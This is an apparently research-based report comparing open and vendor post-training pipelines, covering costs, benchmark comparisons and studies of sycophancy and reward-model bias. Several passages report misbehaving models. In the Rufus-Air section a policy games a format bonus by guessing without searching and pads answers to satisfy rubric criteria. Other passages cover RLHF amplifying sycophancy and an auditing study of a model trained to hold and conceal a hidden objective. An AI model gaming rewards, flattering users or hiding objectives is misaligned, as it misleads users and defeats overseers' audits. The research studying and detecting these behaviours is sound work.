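Public software can be slow without careful engineering. Generating text one word at a time leaves most of a graphics processor's capacity idle, and Yan and colleagues measured utilisation below 40% during generation. A few long answers can also delay scoring for the whole batch, because it starts only when the last answer is finished. Yan and colleagues' system begins scoring an answer while the policy is still writing it. It also starts a few more answers than it needs, updates the policy once enough are ready and carries the unfinished ones over to the next step.

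On one task, training a 7-billion-parameter model to a given reward took 4,300 minutes with TRL's version of PPO and 2,300 with the new system. On eight processors, that is about 573 processor-hours compared with 307. Across four tests, the new system was 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast, with no visible loss of quality. A large company would presumably have staff to find savings like this, but an academic group using TRL without modification would need nearly twice as much computing time.

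Another way to save time is to let the policy keep generating answers without waiting for each update. The answers then come from a slightly outdated copy of the policy. Yan and colleagues found that when the lag reached five updates, learning slowed and the final model was worse.

Two copies of a model can assign different probabilities to the same text even when their weights match, because many libraries use one program to generate text quickly and another to train, and the two may round numbers differently. If the training program gave each word of a 500-word answer a probability 1% lower than the generating program did, its probability for the whole answer would be 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1%, of the generating program's figure. Real discrepancies partly cancel out, but they can still distort training with an algorithm like PPO, which compares old and new probabilities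 to decide how far to change the model.

### Code without the experience of running it

Verma (2026) argues in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* that such problems are the main obstacle for outsiders. He used veRL, TRL, OpenRLHF and NeMo-RL for his own training runs and thinks highly of them, but writes that "the frameworks are code, not judgment". The documentation explains what each setting does, but not which value to choose or what a run looks like when it is about to fail.

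He gives the example of a setting that limits how much of a processor's memory the generating program can use. In his setup, training worked at one of two ordinary-looking values, 0.6 and 0.8, and ran out of memory at the other. The information that would have prevented this was scattered across bug reports, blog posts and discussion threads.

More serious failures can look like success. In one run, the training score stayed at a healthy-looking 0.50 while the model's accuracy on a separate test fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In another comparison, several models ranked in a different order on a 36-question test than on a 500-question test. Verma compares this with an earlier problem in reinforcement learning, where Henderson and colleagues showed that random seeds, settings and codebase differences could change results enough to make the published literature hard to interpret. Papers still mostly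 report the runs that worked, so newcomers can't learn from them what failure looks like.

His evidence applies only partly to RLHF. He covers training with verifiable rewards on one to eight processors, and deliberately leaves out reward models trained on people's preferences. The book is also one engineer's account of his own runs, written to fill the gap it describes. But many of the failures he reports come from the software that generates responses and trains the model, which RLHF also uses. RLHF adds a reward model that can itself be wrong, so bad runs are likely to be harder to diagnose.

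Experience also matters when buying human data. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks. The buyer has to work out the instructions during the first weeks, when much of the data may be unusable, and should see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. A team without a working pipeline may instead pay for comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks even experienced developers probably waste millions of dollars on data they never use. Unlike a company, a university group with one grant can't absorb such losses as a cost of learning.

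### Part by part

In the table, "level" means that outsiders can obtain roughly what at least some developers use, and "behind" means that developers have something clearly better. "Unknown" means that developers haven't published enough for a comparison.

| Part | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from real users | Behind | Public sets contain hundreds of thousands of prompts or more, but large developers can also draw on their own products, and some receive far more of Arena's traffic. |
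| Human comparisons | Behind | The public sets compare answers from older models, and outsiders can rarely afford to keep collecting new ones. |
| Comparisons judged by models | Unknown | Skywork's collection shows that outsiders can work at a very large scale, but developers don't publish the accuracy of their own judges. |
| Labelling instructions | Behind | NVIDIA has published its guidelines for HelpSteer3, but contracts keep most commercial instructions secret. |
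| Reward models | Unknown | Open models score well on public benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic release neither their reward models nor their scores. |
| Training software | Level with NVIDIA and Zhipu; unknown for OpenAI and Anthropic | NVIDIA and Zhipu publish libraries that they use themselves. |
| Experience of running the process | Behind | Developers have repeated it over many models, while outsiders have few records of failed runs to learn from. The direct evidence is mostly from individual practitioners. |

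## Complete open recipes tested against vendors' own models

A few teams have published a whole post-training process and run it on a base model that a large developer had also post-trained. Comparing the two finished models on the same tests is a more direct way to see how good a model outsiders can make than rating each part of the process separately.

### Why both sides should start from the same base

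A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. If a university's small model loses to ChatGPT, the cause could be its size, its pretraining text or its post-training, and the scores alone can't separate them. When two teams post-train the same base model, the size and pretraining are identical, so any difference larger than noise must come from the post-training.

One team should also run all the tests, because the set-up can affect scores more than the training does. In Tau2-Bench, a test of customer service, a second model plays the customer. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in Amazon's *Rufus-Air* that changing that model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 5 raised the same assistant's score on retail tasks from 57.0 to 80.7.

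The method still has limits. It compares everything in the two processes at once, including the computing budget and the date. A team that starts a year later can learn from better models and train for newer benchmarks. The base model may also reflect some of the vendor's post-training experience, for instance if the vendor mixed conversations or worked solutions into the end of pretraining.

### Tülu 3 against Llama 3.1

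The best-known early test is *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its first author also wrote the RLHF textbook. The team post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on comparisons between their own model's answers and those of other models, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for mathematics and following precise instructions.

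They released the weights, training code, prompts, preference data, a reward model and a checkpoint for each stage. That covers at least six of the eight items a developer could publish. At the time, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data.

The table compares Tülu 3 with Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version. The last row is calculated from the published scores, excluding the two measures above it.

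| Measure (Tülu 3 / Llama 3.1 Instruct) | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all benchmarks | 65.1 / 62.9 | 76.2 / 74.1 | 80.7 / 79.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 34.5 / 24.2 | 49.8 / 33.4 | 51.4 / 38.5 |
| Safety | 85.5 / 75.2 | 88.3 / 76.5 | 86.7 / 86.8 |
| Average of the remaining benchmarks | 66.1 / 65.6 | 77.7 / 78.0 | 83.6 / 83.1 |

Tülu 3 led Meta's own models by about two points overall at every size, but the two scored almost the same on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following exact instructions. Nearly all of the lead came from AlpacaEval and, in the two smaller models, from safety. In AlpacaEval, a model judges which of two answers is better, with a correction for length. The open recipe therefore did best at producing preferred answers, which is what Meta had bought six rounds of human comparisons to improve.

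That result may overstate Tülu 3's quality. Two of its released preference datasets have UltraFeedback in their names, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Those labels could raise Tülu 3's score when a model also judges the test, and human judges might have preferred Meta's version. Lambert and colleagues had also used these benchmarks to guide development. They kept a second set of tests that they didn't look at until the end, but the scores above come from the first set.

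The intermediate checkpoints show how each training stage changed the scores. In the largest model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 30.4 to 49.8 but lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards then raised MATH to 67.3 and AlpacaEval slightly, to 51.4. Meta hasn't released the equivalent checkpoints for Llama 3.1 Instruct, so nobody outside the company can make the same comparison across its six rounds of training.

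### Ai2's later recipes

Ai2 then post-trained base models it had pretrained itself. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that its 13-billion-parameter model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the next generation, which has one version that answers directly and another that reasons at length first. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Ai2 says the larger reasoning model is the strongest fully open one it knows of and comes close to Qwen 3 32B, though it was trained on about a sixth as many tokens.

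These are good results for the whole open process, from pretraining text to finished model. They can't show how Ai2's post-training compares with Alibaba's, because the base models also differ.

The recipes also depend on competing vendors' models. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account from the team, Ai2 distilled both post-training recipes from a variety of leading open and closed models. An outsider who does this inherits some of the vendors' post-training through their models' answers, presumably including whatever human preferences shaped those answers.

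Ai2 later showed how much a recipe's results can depend on training time. It resumed the reinforcement learning run for the larger reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 processors (about 113,000 processor-hours), making more passes over the same data, VentureBeat reports. Scores rose by more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of unusual instructions, and by more than five on the AIME mathematics competition. The first release had therefore stopped well short of what the recipe could do. A team that repeated the recipe with less computing time would probably have mistaken the shortfall for a flaw in the method.

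Outsiders do repeat these recipes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, re-ran the post-training with Ai2's scripts. Its DPO run had the same settings as the one in Ai2's public logs and took the same 2,905 steps. The supervised fine-tuning differed only in that the script's default averaged the training loss over the words in each small batch, whereas Ai2's logged run summed it. With averaging, each word in a batch of 100 words counts ten times as much as a word in a batch of 1,000, so short answers have more influence. The difference was visible only because Ai2 had published its logs as well as its code.

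### Rufus-Air's eight stages

In October 2026, Ai2 announced Olmo-core 3, an open system for training larger, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. Amazon's Rufus-Air, a recipe from September 2026, already starts from such a model, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters at a time. Zhipu published both the base and its own post-trained version, GLM-4.5-Air, so Amazon's recipe can be compared with Zhipu's on the same base.

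Chang and colleagues trained the model in eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. A node in the table is a machine with eight NVIDIA H200 processors.

| Stage | Source of the reward | One measured effect | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None; the model imitates 9 million examples | Beats GLM-4.5-Air on four of five tests | 64 |
| Reasoning | Automatic checks of answers | GPQA (science questions), 68.2 to 73.5 | 8 |
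| Programming | Unit tests | LiveCodeBench, 68.6 to 75.9 | 32 |
| Instruction following | Automatic checks and a model judge | MultiChallenge (long conversations), 31.1 to 55.8 | 8 |
| General tool use | Automatic check of the final state | Tau2-Bench retail, 74.0 to 83.8 | 16 |
| Programming agent | Unit tests | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 38.8 to 40.2 | 16 |
| Web search agent | A model judge | BrowseComp, 34.2 to 37.2 | 16 |
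| RLHF | A reward model | Arena-Hard v2 creative writing, 38.6 to 53.0 | 8, plus 1 for the reward model |

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily the policy could exploit each reward. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is hard to fake, so training on these problems starts early and runs for as long as it is useful. A reward model's score for an open-ended answer is the easiest to exploit, so RLHF goes last, where the policy has the least time to exploit it. This order doesn't protect the earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same parameters. They say only that the order worked, and they didn't test it against others.

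In their report, the team is unusually frank about rewards that went wrong, a kind of experience Verma found missing from the public literature. In the search stage, the policy received a small bonus for putting an answer in the required format, and it learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. In the instruction stage, the team tried giving the judge about ten criteria per task, some of them optional. The policy began writing long, repetitive answers that covered as many criteria as possible, so the team went back to required criteria.

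After the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model already outscored Zhipu's finished model on IFBench (57.8 to 33.6) and AIME 2025 (90.8 to 84.2). It trailed only on GPQA. All the training examples came from 17 public datasets, and Amazon paid nobody to write new ones. But language models, including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, had written many of the answers in those datasets. Other open-weight models wrote some of the prompts, filtered out unsolvable problems and judged answers later in the process.

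Rufus-Air therefore tests what outsiders can do when several companies give away strong post-trained models, but not how they would manage without those models. The teachers needn't be closed models, though. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on demonstrations from five teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five at the tasks but the worst teacher. Its student averaged 11.9% on three tests, while the student of a compressed version of Zhipu's open-weight GLM-4.7 averaged 18.2%.

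### The RLHF stage and its three failed data choices

Chang and colleagues added RLHF at the end because the model's answers had grown longer during training without becoming more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked them for harmful or incoherent content. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to answers from the current policy.

They use "RLHF" to mean reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, whatever the source of its labels. Nobody at Amazon compared answers for this stage. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork-Reward-V2, whose labels came only partly from people, so the stage fully meets the preference reading (b) but only partly meets the strict reading (a).

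The team considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts for the policy to answer. Before training, it used the reward model to score the preferred and rejected answers in each dataset.

| Source of prompts | Usable examples | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
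| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

Training on HelpSteer3 failed, although the differences had suggested it was the set this reward model could judge best. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, and Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model couldn't reliably score answers to HelpSteer3's more complex prompts. The reward model had separated other models' answers from 2024 well, but, as with the benchmarks in the previous section, this didn't carry over to the policy's own answers.

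Prompts for instruction following and tool use failed for a similar reason, since the reward model couldn't tell whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints. Training on all the HH-RLHF prompts also damaged programming and instruction following. The team removed the examples with empty, missing or otherwise broken answers, nearly a third of the total, and used the remaining 75,815 prompts.

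So the final stage of Amazon's 2026 recipe uses the oldest and easiest prompts of the three, from a dataset whose preferred answers average 79 tokens. Harder prompts were freely available, but Amazon had no public reward model that could grade the answers to them. Public reward models don't seem good enough yet for difficult open-ended prompts, whatever developers' private ones are like.

A length penalty kept the policy from padding its answers. It lowered the score of an answer that was too long, but only if the score was positive. This rule is slightly odd because zero has no particular meaning on a Bradley–Terry scale, so whether a long answer is penalized depends partly on an arbitrary offset in the reward model's scores.

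On Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a model judge compares each answer with one from a 2023 version of GPT-4. RLHF raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The second gain looks more than twice as large, but win rates are compressed near the top. The Bradley–Terry formula puts both on one scale:

strength relative to the reference = ln(win rate / (1 − win rate)).

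The strength rises from 1.59 to 2.10 on hard prompts and from −0.47 to 0.12 on creative writing. If the formula holds, the model after RLHF would beat its pre-RLHF version about 62% of the time on hard prompts and 64% on creative writing. Scores on the other tests the team tracked during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points.

### What it cost

Supervised fine-tuning used most of the computing that Amazon can account for. It took 512 processors about 13 days, or 160,000 processor-hours, which would cost $480,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Test scores stopped improving during the first of three passes over the data, and the later stages start from a checkpoint just over halfway through the run. Stopping at that checkpoint would reduce the cost to about $256,000.

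RLHF was small by comparison. The released model comes from iteration 29, and each batch had 768 prompts with five answers per prompt. If an iteration is one batch, the reward model scored about 111,000 answers, and the policy was trained on fewer than a third of the available prompts. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 human comparisons would cost $375,000. Amazon avoided that cost by using a public reward model, which meant relying on someone else's labels.

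Tool use adds other costs. The service that runs programs safely for the programming agent costs about $10,000 a month to maintain, and one run of the BrowseComp test costs a few hundred dollars in search fees.

Chang and colleagues write that a team with tens of nodes could follow the recipe. That scale fits a well-funded company or a national computing centre better than most university groups. The components are mostly public, including the slime software, which the team adapted, but the team built its own system for running agents. All 22 authors were at Amazon when they did the work.

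### Against GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3

Chang and colleagues ran the same tests on Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air and on INTELLECT-3, which the company Prime Intellect post-trained from the same base model in 2025. The table gives 10 of the 20 results.

| Benchmark | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air (vendor) | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
| MultiChallenge | 65.8 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 89.1 | 55.0 | 54.6 |
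| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 82.6 |
| GPQA | 75.6 | 73.9 | 72.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 70.1 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 93.0 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| BrowseComp | 37.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 42.7 | 24.7 | 25.8 |

Rufus-Air beats the vendor's model on 19 of the 20 comparisons, often by a wide margin. On this evidence, outsiders can match or beat a vendor's own model, at least when it is an open-weight model from the year before.

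Amazon had a considerable advantage in working later, though. Zhipu released GLM-4.5-Air in 2025 and has since moved on to GLM-5, whose post-training is much more elaborate. Amazon could use another year's worth of public data and train with newer benchmarks in mind. For example, one of its 17 datasets contains synthetic customer service conversations made for Tau2-style tasks, which probably helps explain the 60-point lead on telecom. Chang and colleagues screened their data for copies of test questions, but that doesn't rule out practice on similar tasks. The two models are much closer on AIME and GPQA, which are older and which every developer trains for.

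INTELLECT-3 is a useful check because it is closer in time to the vendor's model. It beats GLM-4.5-Air on 8 of the 20 results and loses on 12, so an outside company working in the same year as Zhipu produced a roughly comparable model, though somewhat weaker overall. Public post-training may be able to match an open-weight vendor's after a delay of a year or less.

None of the 20 results measures safety, even though preventing harmful answers was one reason for the RLHF stage. A vendor with millions of users may accept lower scores on other tests to make its model refuse harmful requests more reliably, and this comparison would include the lower scores but not the safety improvement.

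### Whether preference is where the gap remains

Rufus-Air loses to Zhipu's own model only on creative writing, which unit tests can't grade. Outsiders may have caught up on tasks where a program can check the answer, but still lag where people's taste is the only guide. That would fit the trouble they have getting fresh human comparisons.

Some other scores fit it too. Both outside efforts trail Zhipu on creative writing, INTELLECT-3 by 15 points. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which has a different base and a preference stage trained largely on human judgements, scored 61.5, almost the same as GLM-4.5-Air. Rufus-Air was 22 points behind Zhipu before RLHF, and RLHF with a public reward model closed about two-thirds of that gap.

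Raoof and colleagues provide a rough scale for how much of the remaining 7.3 points could be chance. They compared three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs on an 8-billion-parameter agent model, which differed only in the stopping point and, for one run, the learning rate. The runs' averages differed by 1.6 points on the main benchmarks and 2.0 on the others. Testing a single checkpoint twice changed most individual scores by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and one score, from a test with only 50 tasks, by about 11.

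The gap in creative writing is several times the difference between those runs, but it is a single score, and single scores vary more than averages do. Terminal-Bench results for the same three runs ranged from 8.6 to 13.5. Agent training on a small model may also be more or less noisy than RLHF on a large one. Suppose the creative writing test has 250 prompts. The standard error of each win rate is then about 3 points, and that of the difference between two models about 4.4. A gap of 7.3 would be suggestive but not conclusive, while INTELLECT-3's gap of 15 would be hard to put down to luck. (Both models answered the same prompts, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise than this.)

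By the same standard, a few of Rufus-Air's wins are doubtful. Its leads of 0.2 points on AIME 2026 and 1.7 on GPQA are too small to count. It leads by 4.1 points on AIME 2025, but when Chang and colleagues re-ran that test on one unchanged checkpoint, with fewer attempts per problem than in the final comparison, the score changed by 4.6 points.

A larger worry is that Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the Arena-Hard comparisons, and nobody repeated them with another model or with people. The gap might reflect bias in its judgments. The win rates are also a little strange, since one would expect a 2025 model to beat a 2023 version of GPT-4 on hard prompts more than 55% of the time. The gap in creative writing is modest too, at 60.3% for GLM-4.5-Air and 53.0% for Rufus-Air. By the Bradley–Terry formula, GLM-4.5-Air would win about 57% of direct comparisons between the two.

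During RLHF, Amazon's team checked every five steps how the reward model scored the policy's answers to Arena-Hard prompts. If these checks influenced when the team stopped training, Rufus-Air's final scores would be slightly too high. Rufus-Air still lost on creative writing, so the monitoring can't explain that gap.

Even if the gap is real, it may have causes other than a lack of human comparisons. General chat supplied only 12% of the training tokens in the first stage, and the RLHF prompts mostly called for short answers. The length penalty may also have hurt stories more than explanations. The team has no creative writing score from any checkpoint earlier than the one RLHF started from, so it is unclear whether the model always wrote badly or lost the ability during six stages of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Chang and colleagues haven't tried a reward model tuned for style,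 which might fix much of the problem using public components.

Tülu 3 is the best counterexample. Its open recipe beat the vendor's own model by 10 to 16 points on the one test that depended on preference. Rufus-Air itself leads by 34 points on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, which the same judge scored in the same way. It already led by 28 points before RLHF, so the lead probably reflects better reasoning and programming more than better taste. Still, it shows that a model can win on preference overall without winning on style.

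There is some evidence of a remaining gap in taste, but it is limited. It rests mainly on one benchmark with one judge, and on two outside models that share a base. A better test would have people compare the two models' stories blind, and it would be inexpensive. At the central rate of the earlier estimate, 2,000 such comparisons would cost $7,500, or $22,500 with three readers for each pair.

### Why closed models escape the test

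OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their main models, so nobody outside OpenAI can post-train the base model of GPT-6 Astra with a public recipe and see whether the result is better than OpenAI's version. Any comparison between a closed model and an open one also reflects differences in size, pretraining data and computing power, and the person making it may not know how large the closed model is.

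The closest substitute is to compare a closed model with an open recipe applied to a base model of similar ability. The largest Tülu 3 model and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o come nearest to this, since they scored about the same on knowledge tests.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 405B | GPT-4o (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 88.6 | 83.3 |
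| MATH | 67.3 | 68.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.9 | 97.0 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| Safety | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 51.4 | 65.0 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | 80.7 | 81.6 |

OpenAI's model was less than a point ahead on average across the ten benchmarks, but Tülu 3 was ahead by about half a point when AlpacaEval is excluded. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI's main advantage were in preference training, but there are other possible explanations. AlpacaEval's standard judge is a GPT-4 model, which may give higher scores to its own family's style. A stronger base model could also write better prose without scoring higher on multiple-choice questions about facts.

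The comparison is also nearly two years old. Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of post-training since then, so a gap measured on GPT-4o can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6 Astra. A developer could compare its closed model with an open recipe on the same base without publishing any weights. It would need to run a recipe such as Tülu 3 or Rufus-Air on its own base model, report the scores beside those of its product, and let somebody else choose the tests.

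## What outside researchers have learned, and what access they needed

Outside researchers can't rerun OpenAI's or Anthropic's post-training, but they have studied the parts they could download or build themselves. Much of this work is about sycophancy, because developers and users recognise it as a failure and because people's preferences are an obvious possible cause. How far researchers could trace sycophancy, or any other habit, to its cause has depended on what they had access to.

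### Public comparisons

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's comparisons reward an assistant for agreeing with the user. The team was based at Anthropic, so they were not strictly outsiders, but they used only the public HH-RLHF dataset for this part of the study.

They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, which was less assertive and which better matched the user's beliefs. Each feature counted as 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer had more of it. A regression then gave every feature a weight:

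P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(sum of weight × feature).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with 23 named features in place of a reward model's score. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the team had held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the features accounted for nearly all of the large model's accuracy.

No single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer with three features that would each raise its chance from 50% to 56% would win about 67% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive one. Truthfulness also helped, so the crowdworkers seem to have rewarded honesty and, mildly, agreement.

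But users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. They applied this to HH-RLHF, votes from Arena and Meta's Community Alignment dataset. The "gap" in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

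| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

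That fits HH-RLHF reasonably well, with a gap of about 15 points for valid factual claims, but it fits Arena less well. Among the kinds of claim the researchers list, Arena's two largest gaps were for invalid and contested moral claims, which a good answer should often dispute. The researchers did this work at Meta and found the least sycophancy in Meta's own dataset. Two other models used as graders gave the same order at the bottom of the ranking, so the result is less likely to be a fluke of the grader.

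They suggest that the datasets differ because the annotators had different roles. An Arena voter picks whichever answer they like, while Meta designed Community Alignment to study differences in values. If so, a developer could reduce the problem by changing whom it asks and what it asks them to judge.

Neither analysis of labels shows the effect of training on them. A slight bias in the comparisons might fade or grow during training, and finding out which requires at least a reward model.

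### Public reward models

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a lean in the reward grows. They started from the penalised objective described in the first section, in which β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the simplest case, a user states a false belief, every answer that agrees gets one reward and every answer that corrects the user gets another. Then

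odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(reward difference / β).

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.1 more reward than correcting. If β is 0.1, training doubles the rate of agreement to 40%. If β is 0.02, as it was for InstructGPT, the rate rises to 97%. If correcting earns the extra 0.1 instead, the rate falls from 20% to 8% with β at 0.1. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, training leaves the rate at zero. The formula assumes that training reaches the ideal solution, which real training only approximates.

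Outsiders can measure whether public reward models give higher rewards to answers that endorse a user's mistake or to answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question. The reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

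Shapira and colleagues then had a model with only supervised fine-tuning write several answers to each prompt, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. When they had more answers to choose from, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. Because they had both versions, they could link the increase to the reinforcement learning stage.

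They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, much as John Schulman suspected after the GPT-4o episode. Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and Arena had the largest gap on invalid moral claims, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for this to test the conjecture.

Reward models can also have preferences that nobody thought to look for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for the reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

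The ten reward models came from the upper part of the same leaderboard, but they ranked 7,350 people, things and concepts quite differently. One put "Sports bra" first, for example, and another put *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The average Kendall correlation between two models was 0.55, which means that, ignoring ties, two of them would put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time.

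Agreement with people was lower. The average correlation with rankings from a website where users vote on such items was 0.29, which is equivalent to putting about 65% of pairs in the same order. Some of the differences look harmful. The website's users ranked "Black people" at about 200, while the average rank across the reward models was about 6,600. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content taught the reward models to give low scores to any mention of certain groups. The website's users aren't a representative sample, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference that large.

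They could not trace the cause, because the developers had documented their training data and methods too poorly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found part of the explanation in the existing language models from which developers usually build reward models. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. Two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences also differed in this way. The one built on Llama ranked "Freedom" highest, and the one built on Gemma ranked "Love" highest. The underlying language models showed the same differences before any training on preferences.

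To see how long the leanings last, the team trained its own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. The difference between the two was largest at the start, narrowed, and then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In further runs, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

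Human comparisons on that scale are expensive, and a team with fewer may get a reward model whose values come partly from Meta's or Google's pretraining, even if every comparison came from the people the team wanted to represent. Amazon's Rufus-Air team used a ready-made public reward model, so it presumably brought in some values from pretraining too.

The experiments measured reward scores rather than the behaviour of assistants trained on them. In their first study, Christian and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear how such biases interact with the policy's own pretraining and the drift penalty. They also wrote in 2025 that no major industrial or non-profit laboratory had openly released a reward model, but Ai2 had published one with Tülu 3.

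### Models trained for an experiment

Researchers who train a model themselves know what went into it and can change one thing at a time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this to find out whether training with rubrics can make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each of 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and didn't mention sycophancy in the instructions. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

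They trained one copy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on each rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, and those trained on the opposites 36.9%. The difference was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, and it was still growing when the runs stopped.

The increase in sycophancy is small, and the team chose values that seemed likely to produce it. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not that this happens often in practice. The result still matters because NVIDIA and DeepSeek now train with rubrics.

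For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers built a model with a known flaw and had teams search for it. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), training gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then further training taught it to hide them. One was that reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Another was that they penalise a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin.

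This is a good test case for audits of preference training because the flaw concerns the reward rather than any one subject. An auditor who noticed chocolate in a strange recipe might attribute it to a quirk of the training text. To understand the flaw, they would have to work out what the recipe had in common with odd habits in code.

*Diff Mining* compares logits, the raw scores from which a language model calculates the probability of each next token, and looks for tokens whose scores differ. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" stood out, as did "AI", which pointed to the theme connecting the 52 planted beliefs. The method is promising, but "chocolate" is easier to interpret for a reader who already has the list of beliefs than for an auditor who doesn't.

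A game like this is the closest thing to an experiment on access, because the organisers can decide what each team gets to see. Anthropic's had four teams, which is too few to measure how much access matters. Suppose one team in such a game has less access than the other three, and exactly one team fails. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the team with less access was the one that failed. Dividing the four teams evenly would not help much, because if two teams failed, there would still be a one in six chance that they were the two with less access. With ten teams divided evenly and five failures, the equivalent chance would be one in 252.

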